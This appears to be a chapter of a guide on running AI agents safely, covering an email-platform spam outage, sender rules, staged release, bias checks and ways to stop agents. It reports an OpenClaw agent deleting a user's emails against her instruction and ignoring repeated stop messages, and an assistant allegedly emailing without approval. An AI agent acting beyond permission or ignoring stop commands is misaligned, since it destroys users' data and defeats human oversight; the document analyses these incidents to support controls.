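On 19 August 2026, customers of AgentMail, which provides email inboxes for AI agents, could not send any email for almost eight hours. The company explained why in *Outbound email disruption on August 19, 2026* (2026).

A small number of AgentMail accounts sent unsolicited email. AgentMail had systems to detect and suspend abusive accounts, but the senders stayed within the limits on each account by spreading their activity over several.

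AgentMail sends its customers' mail through Amazon Web Services (AWS), which monitors the traffic on its platform. The unsolicited email damaged the reputation of the infrastructure all AgentMail customers shared. At 6:40 a.m. Pacific time, AWS paused all of AgentMail's sending, which cut off legitimate customers along with the spammers.

AgentMail identified and suspended the accounts responsible and blocked their sending patterns, but AWS had to review the changes before service could be restored. AgentMail says it took longer to reach the right team because circumstances at AWS left it without access to the usual channels for urgent problems. Sending resumed at about 2:35 p.m.

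The company listed six changes to its safeguards:

- stricter limits on how many different people a new account can contact
- blocking of suspicious or unwanted content before it goes out
- immediate suspension of accounts that reach set levels of abuse, bounces or complaints
- automatic enforcement of unsubscribe requests, bounces and complaints, so that the same addresses get no further mail
- monitoring across related accounts, so that opening more accounts does not get around a limit
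- better separation between customers, so that AgentMail can stop one abusive sender without affecting the others

Monitoring related accounts addresses the gap the spammers used, provided AgentMail can tell which accounts are related. Separating customers, which AgentMail described as still under way, would protect other customers the next time someone sends spam, though it would not prevent the spam itself. The incident report omits the number of accounts and messages, and whether a person or an agent decided to spread the mail across accounts.

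AWS's pause protected recipients, but it was a crude limit because it applied to the whole service. The spam came from a sender with several accounts, so the limits on single accounts had been too narrow to catch it, and AgentMail had no working limit on a sender's accounts combined.

Stytch, which handles logins for other companies' apps, had a similar failure two days earlier. Spammers abused its free accounts and used up its sending quota with its main email provider, according to Stytch's *Emails not being delivered* (2026). For three hours, people who requested a login link or a password reset never received it. Stytch does not mention AI agents, but the incident shows that one group of users can use up a shared quota for everyone when there are no smaller limits within it. Stytch could have reserved part of its quota for paying customers' login emails.

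An engineer switched to a backup provider within 20 minutes. That provider's system reported each message as accepted but did not deliver it, because of the earlier spam. Stytch received customer reports an hour into the outage and took almost two more hours to confirm what was happening. A similar status report could mislead an operator of agents.

### Rules that mailbox providers enforce

Email providers set their own limits on the mail they receive. These limits apply whether a person, an ordinary mailing program or an AI agent wrote the message, so the provider doesn't need to find out which.

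Most of the rules start with authentication, because a provider can't count a domain's messages reliably if other people can forge its name. SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. DKIM adds a digital signature that ties each message to a domain. The domain's owner uses DMARC to tell receiving servers what to do with messages that fail these checks.

Google's *Email sender guidelines* require anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to use all three. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* counts messages from subdomains towards the main domain's total, so a company that sends 2,500 from its main domain and 2,500 from a promotions subdomain is a bulk sender. A domain that reaches the threshold on a single day keeps that status permanently. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* uses the same threshold for Outlook.com.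 Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* sets similar standards but gives no daily number.

| Provider | Authentication | Complaint rate | Opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SPF, DKIM and DMARC for bulk senders | Below 0.1%, and never 0.3% | One click for marketing; sender must act within 48 hours |
| Yahoo | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Below 0.3% | One click for marketing; sender must act within 2 days |
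| Microsoft | SPF, DKIM and DMARC above 5,000 a day | No figure given | Clear and easy to use |

The complaint limits are strict. For a sender whose 5,000 messages a day all reach Gmail inboxes, five complaints a day is a rate of 0.1 per cent and fifteen is 0.3 per cent. Delivery gets worse above 0.1 per cent. A bulk sender above 0.3 per cent also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row. Yahoo bases its rate only on messages that reached the inbox, so mail that went straight to the spam folder doesn't lower a sender's rate.

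Penalties for breaking the other rules have become harsher. Google began stepping up enforcement in November 2025 and may now temporarily or permanently reject mail from senders that don't comply. Microsoft moves unauthenticated bulk mail to the junk folder and may then reject it.

Counting emails by domain catches some of what a per-agent limit misses. The iLands agents wrote from addresses on the platform's domain, so Google would add their messages together. At 81,000 emails a day, the platform would count as a bulk sender if one message in sixteen went to a personal Gmail account. It would then have to include one-click unsubscribe in every promotional email, however few messages each agent had sent.

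These rules leave several gaps. Google's apply only to mail sent to personal accounts, so they would not protect a professor whose university uses Google Workspace. Authentication shows which domain sent a message but not whether anyone wanted it, and a competent spammer can pass all three checks. A sender can also register several domains and keep each one below 5,000 messages. Finally, complaint rates become useful only after people have received the mail and some have reported it.

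Limits at the receiving end can also block senders who did nothing wrong. Several companies often send mail from one IP address, the number that identifies a server on the internet. Google sets a quota for each address, and when one sender uses it up, every domain on that address has to stop sending.

### A law that requires limits before action

US financial regulation goes further than the email rules by requiring firms to block certain actions before they happen. The market access rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. Their systems must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because they duplicate earlier orders or have an unreasonable price or size. The size check can apply to a single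 order or to all orders sent within a short period, so splitting a large mistaken order into small ones should not get it through.

With narrow exceptions, the broker must run these controls itself rather than leave them to the customer. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that errors in automated trading "can rapidly compound" and spread to other firms. It calls it critically important to stop erroneous orders before they reach the market. The check can be manual if people handle an order entirely by hand, but it must be automatic if any electronic system is involved. A broker that uses separate control systems for different exchanges must coordinate them, because otherwise each system could stay within its own limit while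 the broker's total went far over its overall limit.

The rule does not set the thresholds. A broker has to use reasonable business judgement, and the staff expect it to be able to show how each threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. This flexibility is sensible because a limit that is safe for a large bank could ruin a small broker, but it also lets a firm set a limit too high to be effective. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, reports unreasonable thresholds, checks that left out some order types, and firms that relied on a vendor's controls without understanding them. Knight Capital was also subject to the rule, but its $2 million limit could not block an order.

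A similar duty for AI agents would fall most naturally on the companies that connect them to the outside world, such as email and payment services. These companies can refuse an action before it takes effect and count actions across all of an operator's instances. The CAN-SPAM Act imposes no such duty and doesn't limit how many messages a sender may send. The comparison with trading works less well for decisions about people, because software can recognise an order for a million shares as a probable mistake, but an unfair rejection has no unusual size or price.

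### Staged release

An operator can also release a new agent in stages, starting it on a small share of the work and widening its use only if checks find no problem. Suppose an operator has 100,000 cases a day and the agent makes a serious mistake in one case out of 1,000. Full release would lead to about 100 serious mistakes on the first day, compared with about one if the agent started with 1 per cent of cases.

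The first stage has to be long enough for a fault to appear. If a fault occurs independently in each interaction with probability q, the chance of never seeing it in n interactions is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/q. For a fault with q = 0.001, the operator needs about 3,000 interactions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. At 1,000 interactions a day, that takes three days.

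If all 3,000 interactions go well, the operator can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below one in 1,000. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 would probably go undetected and then harm about ten people a day after full release. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, the operator would need 30,000 interactions, or a month at the same pace. The longer trial would not harm more people, because a stage of 3/q interactions contains about three faulty ones on average, whatever the fault rate q.

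The calculation assumes that someone would recognise the fault on seeing it. That is reasonable for a deleted file, but finding a gap between groups takes the much larger samples described earlier. The calculation also assumes that the interactions are independent. Three thousand cases from one quiet weekend may not include a fault that appears only when a supplier's service fails, so the first stage should run for a reasonable time as well as cover enough cases.

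The choice of cases can matter more than their number. Suppose 1 per cent of applicants submit handwritten forms and the agent misreads one in ten of them, an overall fault rate of one in 1,000. A random sample of 3,000 applications would include about 30 handwritten forms and three errors. But an operator that starts with an office accepting only online applications could process a million of them without finding the fault. It would learn more by including 30 handwritten forms, which is 3/q when q, the fault rate among those forms, is one in ten. The same applies to small language groups, people with unusual work histories and anyone else who might be missing from the first office's applicants.

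Google recommends a form of staged release to bulk senders. They should start with a low volume, increase it slowly and watch for complaints and errors. If messages start to bounce, they should cut the volume until the errors decline, then build it up again. Suddenly doubling the volume can trigger a limit. Senders that change the format of their emails should also introduce the new format gradually, even if they have sent large volumes for years.

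Google also recommends starting with "engaged users". This helps build a sender's reputation, but it is a poor way to find faults because these recipients are the most likely to welcome the mail and the least likely to complain. An operator that wants to know whether its agent annoys people should include some who rarely open its messages.

Installing an update in stages is not a staged release if the new function stays idle. Knight Capital installed its update over several days, but the orders that triggered the fault began only on the day the update went into full use. To guard against a supplier's changes to a model, an operator can keep using the old version, if the supplier allows it, until the new one has gone through a staged release.

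### Holding rejections until a check

A rate limit reduces the number of unfair decisions an agent makes in a day, but it doesn't make those decisions fairer. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 applications a day from each of two groups, and selects 50 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, so that it selects 100 fewer people a day from the second group. With a limit of 100 applications a day from each group, the daily shortfall drops to ten, but the impact ratio is still 0.8 (40 divided by 50), and the applicants left in the queue face the same disparity.

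The limit does not reduce the number of people who miss out before the employer detects the gap either. The employer needs about 390 decisions from each group for a good chance of detecting this gap, and about 39 people will have missed out by then, whether those decisions took ten hours or four days. The limit helps only after detection. If managers take two days to act on the result, about 20 more people miss out with the limit, compared with 200 without it.

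For decisions, it would be more useful to delay the harmful outcome than to slow down the agent. An employer could hold its rejections in batches:

1. The agent processes applications at full speed, but its rejections are provisional and nobody receives a letter.
2. When the batch is large enough, software compares the groups' selection rates for each position.
3. If the gap is within the permitted range, the employer sends the rejections.
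4. If the gap is too large, the whole batch stays on hold while a person looks for the cause.

If the reviewer finds, for example, that the agent has been marking down applicants for career breaks that don't matter for the job, the employer can correct the instruction and process the batch again before any rejections go out.

The check is more likely to detect bias in larger batches. With 500 applicants in each group, it has about an 89 per cent chance of detecting a gap between 50 and 40 per cent. With 100 in each group, the chance falls to about 30 per cent, so most batches with that gap would pass. An employer with small batches should carry the evidence forward from one to the next, for instance with the betting test. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, even a fair agent will fail about one check in 20, and those batches will wait for a review that finds nothing.

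Some favourable decisions can take effect before review. A lender can approve a loan immediately, since this doesn't use up a place that somebody else might deserve. But an employer with ten interview slots has to hold its invitations as well as its rejections, or the slots may be full before the reviewer finds the problem.

A failed check should lead to a search for the cause, not an automatic adjustment of the totals. A gap may have a legitimate explanation, and discarding results because of race can itself be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than minority candidates. The court held that the city needed strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for discrimination.

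Checking decisions in batches makes applicants wait. With batches of 1,000, a company that receives 1,000 applications a day can fill one in a day, but a company that receives 200 a month would keep its first applicants waiting for five months. Someone who needs a job would probably prefer an early rejection. A small employer could instead run paired tests before using the agent and have a person review each rejection before it goes out, although a reviewer who sees one file at a time may still miss a slight bias.

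## Stopping agents and repairing the damage

Holding rejections in batches gives an employer time to find a fault before it hurts anyone. Once an agent is doing damage, telling it to stop may not be enough.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

Summer Yue, Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026), had used an OpenClaw agent on a small test inbox for weeks before she connected it to her real one in February 2026. According to the posts that Willison reproduces, she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails without asking her.

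According to Yue, her real inbox was too large for the agent's context window, so the software condensed the earlier conversation and lost her instruction.

Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what was going on, then sent "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash every email from before 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended all its processes.

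The lost instruction may not have been the only cause. Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but told another user she might have missed one (Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. Her question restated the rule, though, so the reply doesn't show whether the agent still had the rule before she asked.

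Reports differ on how many emails the agent affected. The agent said it had trashed or archived "hundreds", according to a reply quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Çıtak (2026) says over 200, while Gizmodo reports that Yue lost her entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete emails. The agent's count could be wrong, and archiving an email doesn't delete it. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover most of them.

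### Why a stop should come from outside

Yue's posts don't show why her messages had no effect. The software may have held them until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have received them and continued. Either way, she was relying on the faulty agent to stop itself.

OpenClaw soon expanded the list of chat messages that abort a run. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that", according to OpenClaw's (2026) release notes. The notes don't mention Yue, but Openclaw Newsletter listed the release alongside news of her inbox, and OpenClaw's help pages now list all three of her stop messages. Matching a fixed phrase is more dependable than relying on a model to obey. However, each phrase works only as a message on its own, so "please stop deleting my emails" might not abort the run. According to the help pages, users should still ask the agent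 to end a program it has left running in the background.

An operator can stop an agent from outside without the agent's cooperation. AWS hosts agents for other companies, and its *Stop a running session* describes a command that immediately ends an agent's session, even if the agent has stopped responding. Using the command requires the right permission and the session's ID, so an operator should have both ready before anything goes wrong.

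An operator can also revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords or access tokens that let it use an account. The agent may keep issuing commands, but the mail service will reject them. Revoking a shared credential can stop hundreds of instances at once. It will also cut off any other software that uses that credential, so agents should have credentials that no other software uses.

### What a complete stop requires

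Each way of stopping an agent can leave something running:

| Step | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message in the chat | The current run, if the message works | Background programs and other instances |
| Ending a process | One instance | Other instances and scheduled tasks |
| Revoking a credential | Further use of that account | Use of other accounts and of copied data |
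| Clearing the queue | Actions waiting to happen | New actions by agents still running |

Finding every instance is difficult because agents can start others. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* explains that sub-agents run in their own sessions, with separate commands to list and end them. In Claude Code, one keyboard shortcut cancels the current step and another ends all the session's background sub-agents, according to Anthropic. Closing the window that displays several Claude Code sessions doesn't end those sessions, according to Anthropic's guide to that view. Shavit and colleagues recommend that the original user be able to shut down every sub-agent an agent has started. This requires something other than the agent to keep a list of those sub-agents.

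A stopped agent can also start running again. After a restart, OpenClaw automatically resumes recently interrupted sub-agents, and it can do so even if someone forcibly ended the program. OpenClaw's *Release notes* for version 2026.9.2 present resuming interrupted tasks as an improvement in reliability. This helps after a power cut, but someone who has just stopped a faulty agent needs to turn off automatic recovery before restarting the machine.

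Scheduled tasks can cause the same surprise. Willison reports that if a computer is asleep when Anthropic's Cowork agent is due to run a task, Cowork runs it once the computer wakes. An owner who closes a laptop to stop a daily mailing may therefore only postpone it. After revoking the agent's login to an outside mail service, the operator will need its own login to cancel messages already queued there.

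Stopping an agent halfway through a task can create new problems. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is stopped while arranging a meeting of five people, after sending only two of the invitations. They suggest that an agent should prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that warns anyone already invited that the meeting may not happen. Payments need more care, because an agent stopped after charging a customer but before recording the sale may charge them again when it restarts. Many payment services can prevent this by accepting a unique reference for each payment and ignoring any request that reuses it.

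If the fault is minor, the operator can let each instance finish its current case but give it no new ones. This leaves fewer cases half-finished, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that is deleting a database.

### Checking that access has really ended

Two early users of Instinct, Spear Street Technology's personal assistant, made allegations in August 2026 that show why an operator should verify a revocation.

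Claire Vo, a founder of an AI product business, said that Instinct summarised her emails three hours after she had disconnected it from her Google account. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026), the connection was off, but Instinct had kept copies of emails it had already indexed, the latest dating from before she disconnected. An AI-generated summary, OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, instead describes the assistant as having "continued accessing inboxes". The database's more specific account doesn't support this. The two versions would call for different remedies, because blocking access at Google doesn't remove copies stored elsewhere.

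The other user, Katie Jacobs Stanton of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, alleged that Instinct sent an innocuous email from her account without checking with her. She then disconnected Instinct from her email. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026) records that the company later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised on 26 August, separates revoking access from deleting data. Users can revoke access to their Google account in the settings or by talking to the agent. The settings are safer, because a request made in conversation has the same weakness as Yue's messages. To delete what Instinct has already collected from Google, users can request deletion or delete their Instinct account. According to Google Labs, disconnecting Google's experimental assistant CC, by contrast, does clear the user's data, but deleting an email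 from Gmail doesn't remove it from CC's memory.

After revoking access, an operator should try a harmless action with the old credential and confirm that the service rejects it. One test may not be enough, because some services issue temporary tokens that keep working until they expire. The account's access log will show any later use. Captain Compliance suggests asking the vendor whether disconnecting deletes its copies of stored data or only closes the live connection. An agent that still holds a customer list could write to those customers from a different account.

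### Automatic stops

If an agent works too fast for people to intervene, software can stop it when a warning sign crosses a threshold. Shavit and colleagues compare this to stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading after a steep fall in prices. They also suggest having agents time out periodically until a person reviews their work and lets them continue. Timeouts limit how long a faulty agent can run unattended, even if the operator's monitoring doesn't detect the fault.

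Automatic stops will sometimes halt an agent that is working properly. Suppose a company runs its agents day and night and connects a stop to the hourly CUSUM alarm described earlier, which gives a false alarm about every 465 hours, or about 19 times a year. If each false stop costs $1,000 in lost work, the total is $19,000 a year. If a real fault does $10,000 of damage an hour and the automatic stop ends it three hours sooner than staff could, the stop saves $30,000 per fault. It therefore pays for itself if the company expects at least two such faults every three years.

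The lower threshold discussed earlier would give about 52 false stops a year and catch a modest fault about two hours sooner. The extra false stops would cost $33,000 a year, and catching the fault sooner would save $20,000 each time, so the lower threshold is worthwhile only for a company that expects a fault more often than about every seven months. Stopping an agent can also harm people outside the company. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a malfunctioning agent that is helping in a life-threatening emergency. A company can often reduce the harm from a stop by blocking only one kind of action, such as email to strangers, while the agents continue with everything else.

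Any employee should be able to stop an agent, because a mistaken stop usually does little harm and a delay can do a lot. Fewer people should be able to restart it, and a sales manager with a monthly target should not make that decision alone. After a circuit breaker halts the US stock market, trading usually resumes automatically after 15 minutes, which gives traders time to reconsider. But an agent with a faulty instruction will repeat its mistake however long it is paused, so whoever restarts it should know what went wrong, rerun a case that failed and give the agent only a small share of its work at first.

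Shavit and colleagues propose that when an operator can't or won't stop its own agent, the company that deployed the system or the data centre that runs it should be able to. They add that either might share responsibility for serious harm it could have stopped. AWS used this kind of power when it paused AgentMail's sending. Outsiders could abuse it, for example by sending false complaints to shut down a competitor's agents, so operators need a quick way to appeal a shutdown.

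### Approval before action

An operator can prevent some harm by requiring a person to approve each action. Yue tried this, but her rule existed only as text in a conversation that the software later condensed. A mail program that blocked every deletion without a recorded approval would have enforced the rule even if the agent had lost it.

Approval also depends on what the reviewer sees. Version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw fixed faults that could have shown misleading approval text, so that the agent's computer ran a command different from the one the person thought they had approved.

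The greater difficulty is the number of actions to review. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 actions would take one person about 83 hours, or more than two working weeks. A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would need 11 people reviewing for eight hours each without a break. One person could review them all in a day by spending about three seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to read an email.

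Shavit and colleagues warn that people who must approve many decisions have less time to consider each one, and that approval can become a "rubber stamp". They mention minimum review times as a possible remedy, but a reviewer can wait out a 30-second timer without reading the request. To check whether reviewers are paying attention, an operator could insert harmless test requests that should be rejected and count how many are approved. Airports do something similar by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray screens.

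People can become less cautious even without many approval requests. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the agent had worked on her test inbox for weeks. This is only one case, and it involved growing trust more than fatigue from approving requests. But a person who has approved hundreds of good suggestions has a similar reason to stop reading them closely.

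An operator can save time by having people approve whole batches. Before 10,000 emails go out, a reviewer could check the rule for choosing recipients, the total number and a random sample of 300 messages. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the sample takes two and a half hours. If 1 per cent of the messages are wrong, there is a 95 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one. In the sales company's case, where half of the messages were going to people who had opted out, a sample of ten would almost certainly have revealed the problem, provided the reviewer could also see the list of opt-outs. Sampling is unlikely to catch a rare but disastrous action. If one action in a batch of 10,000 would delete a database, a sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it.

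Rare but dangerous actions are better caught by reviewing every action of a risky type. If 2 per cent of the 10,000 actions involve deletions, large payments or first messages to strangers, reviewing all 200 takes an hour and 40 minutes. Software outside the agent should pick out these actions, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge its risk. This approach suits spam and deletions better than unfair rejections, which software can't identify in advance. For actions that people review only afterwards, Shavit and colleagues recommend keeping a ledger of everything the agent has done. They also say these actions should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

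### Delayed sending and its limits

A delay can make an action reversible for a while. If the mail system holds each message for an hour before sending it, the operator can cancel anything written in the last hour. Password resets and other urgent messages have to be exempt. Railway's 48-hour wait before it deletes a customer's data works the same way.

The delay helps only if someone can spot the fault while the messages are still waiting. Suppose the sales company had held its agents' messages for an hour but still relied on complaints. The messages and the complaints would both have arrived an hour later, and the technician would have stopped the agents five hours after they began. The last hour's messages would still have been waiting, but 288,000 unwanted ones would already have gone out, as many as without the delay. If an alarm based on the number of messages had gone off after five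 minutes and someone had frozen the outgoing mail at once, nobody would have received any.

An operator can't recall an email from somebody else's inbox, but it can send a correction. If the agent emailed people who had opted out, however, an apology would be another unwanted email. In that case, a short notice on the company's website may be better, with individual letters only to people who suffered a real loss.

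Decisions about people are often even harder to reverse. When an employer discovers that its agent unfairly rejected someone, another person may already have the job. Dismissing that person would also be unfair, because they did nothing wrong. The employer can offer the rejected applicant an interview for the next suitable vacancy, but that helps less if the vacancy is two years away.

### Finding the people affected

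To repair the damage, the operator has to know whom the fault harmed. The mail server's log lists everyone who received the spam. If the agent made discriminatory decisions, the operator has to work out what it would have decided in each case without the fault.

A deterministic screening tool always gives the same output for the same input, so an employer that has kept the applications can run them through both the original tool and a corrected version. Anyone whose result changes was affected. In the earlier example of a two-point penalty for applicants over 45, this would identify the 4,000 people in every 100,000 whom the tool wrongly rejected. Researchers could likewise rerun pymetrics's models on old applicants. The comparison is less reliable when the bias comes from training, because a retrained model may differ from the old one in other ways.

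An agent built on a language model may give a different answer each time it runs. Suppose a faulty instruction lowers an applicant's chance of selection from 50 to 40 per cent. If the agent rejected her before the correction and selects her afterwards, that could be luck, since the faulty version would also have selected her in four runs out of ten. To tell the two versions apart for one applicant, the employer would need about 390 runs of each. At the $0.45 per run that Jha and colleagues paid, those runs would cost about $350.

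A person could review an application for much less than it costs to rerun the agent. In the earlier example, the agent rejected 440 women, perhaps 40 of them because of bias. Rerunning it for all 440 would cost about $154,000, while a recruiter who spent 15 minutes on each application could review them all in 110 hours.

Either approach requires records from the time of the decision:

- the application and everything else the agent received, including copies of any web pages it consulted
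- the versions of the model, instructions and tools, with their settings
- the agent's output and every action it took

An operator should keep copies of web pages because the pages may change, and keep outputs because a supplier may withdraw the old model, which would make a rerun impossible. These records contain a lot of personal information, and Vo's complaint shows how people can react when a company keeps more than they expected. The operator should limit who can open the records, use them only for checking and repair, and tell people at the start how long it will keep the records.

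### Notice, fresh review and compensation

Few people can recognise an unfair rejection, so the operator should write to everyone the fault may have affected rather than wait for complaints. The letter should explain in plain language which decision was involved, what went wrong and how to get a fresh review. Any deadline should run from the date of the letter, because the original decision may be a year old.

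The same agent shouldn't do the fresh review. When Yue complained, her agent replied that it had saved her rule to its memory and that the mistake would not happen again. But the new rule was also just text, and nothing in the reply showed that the software would enforce it. A human should review the application without seeing the agent's score, which might influence the result. In the EU, the GDPR gives people the right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions and the right to contest them.

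When a new review can't restore what someone lost, money may be the only remedy. If the operator can't tell which 40 of the 440 women lost a place, it can divide the compensation among all of them. If a place in the next stage was worth $1,100 to an applicant, the total loss is $44,000, or $100 for each woman. This pays 400 women for a loss they didn't suffer and gives the other 40 far too little, so it makes sense only where individual reviews are impractical.

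Compensating each recipient of spam is rarely worthwhile. Someone who spends five seconds deleting an email loses about three cents' worth of time at $20 an hour, which is less than it would cost to send the payment. All 288,000 recipients together lose about $8,000. A regulator can make the company bear that cost through a fine, without anyone having to pay each recipient. Someone who missed a hospital appointment because spam flooded their inbox should be able to claim separately.

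Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. In their example of the unwanted plane ticket to Japan, the model's developer, the company that deployed the agent, the user and the airline could each have prevented the purchase, and each could blame the others. A traveller might spend months disputing one ticket. When the same fault affects thousands of people, it would be better for the operator to pay them first and then recover what it can from its suppliers under contracts signed before it deployed the agent.
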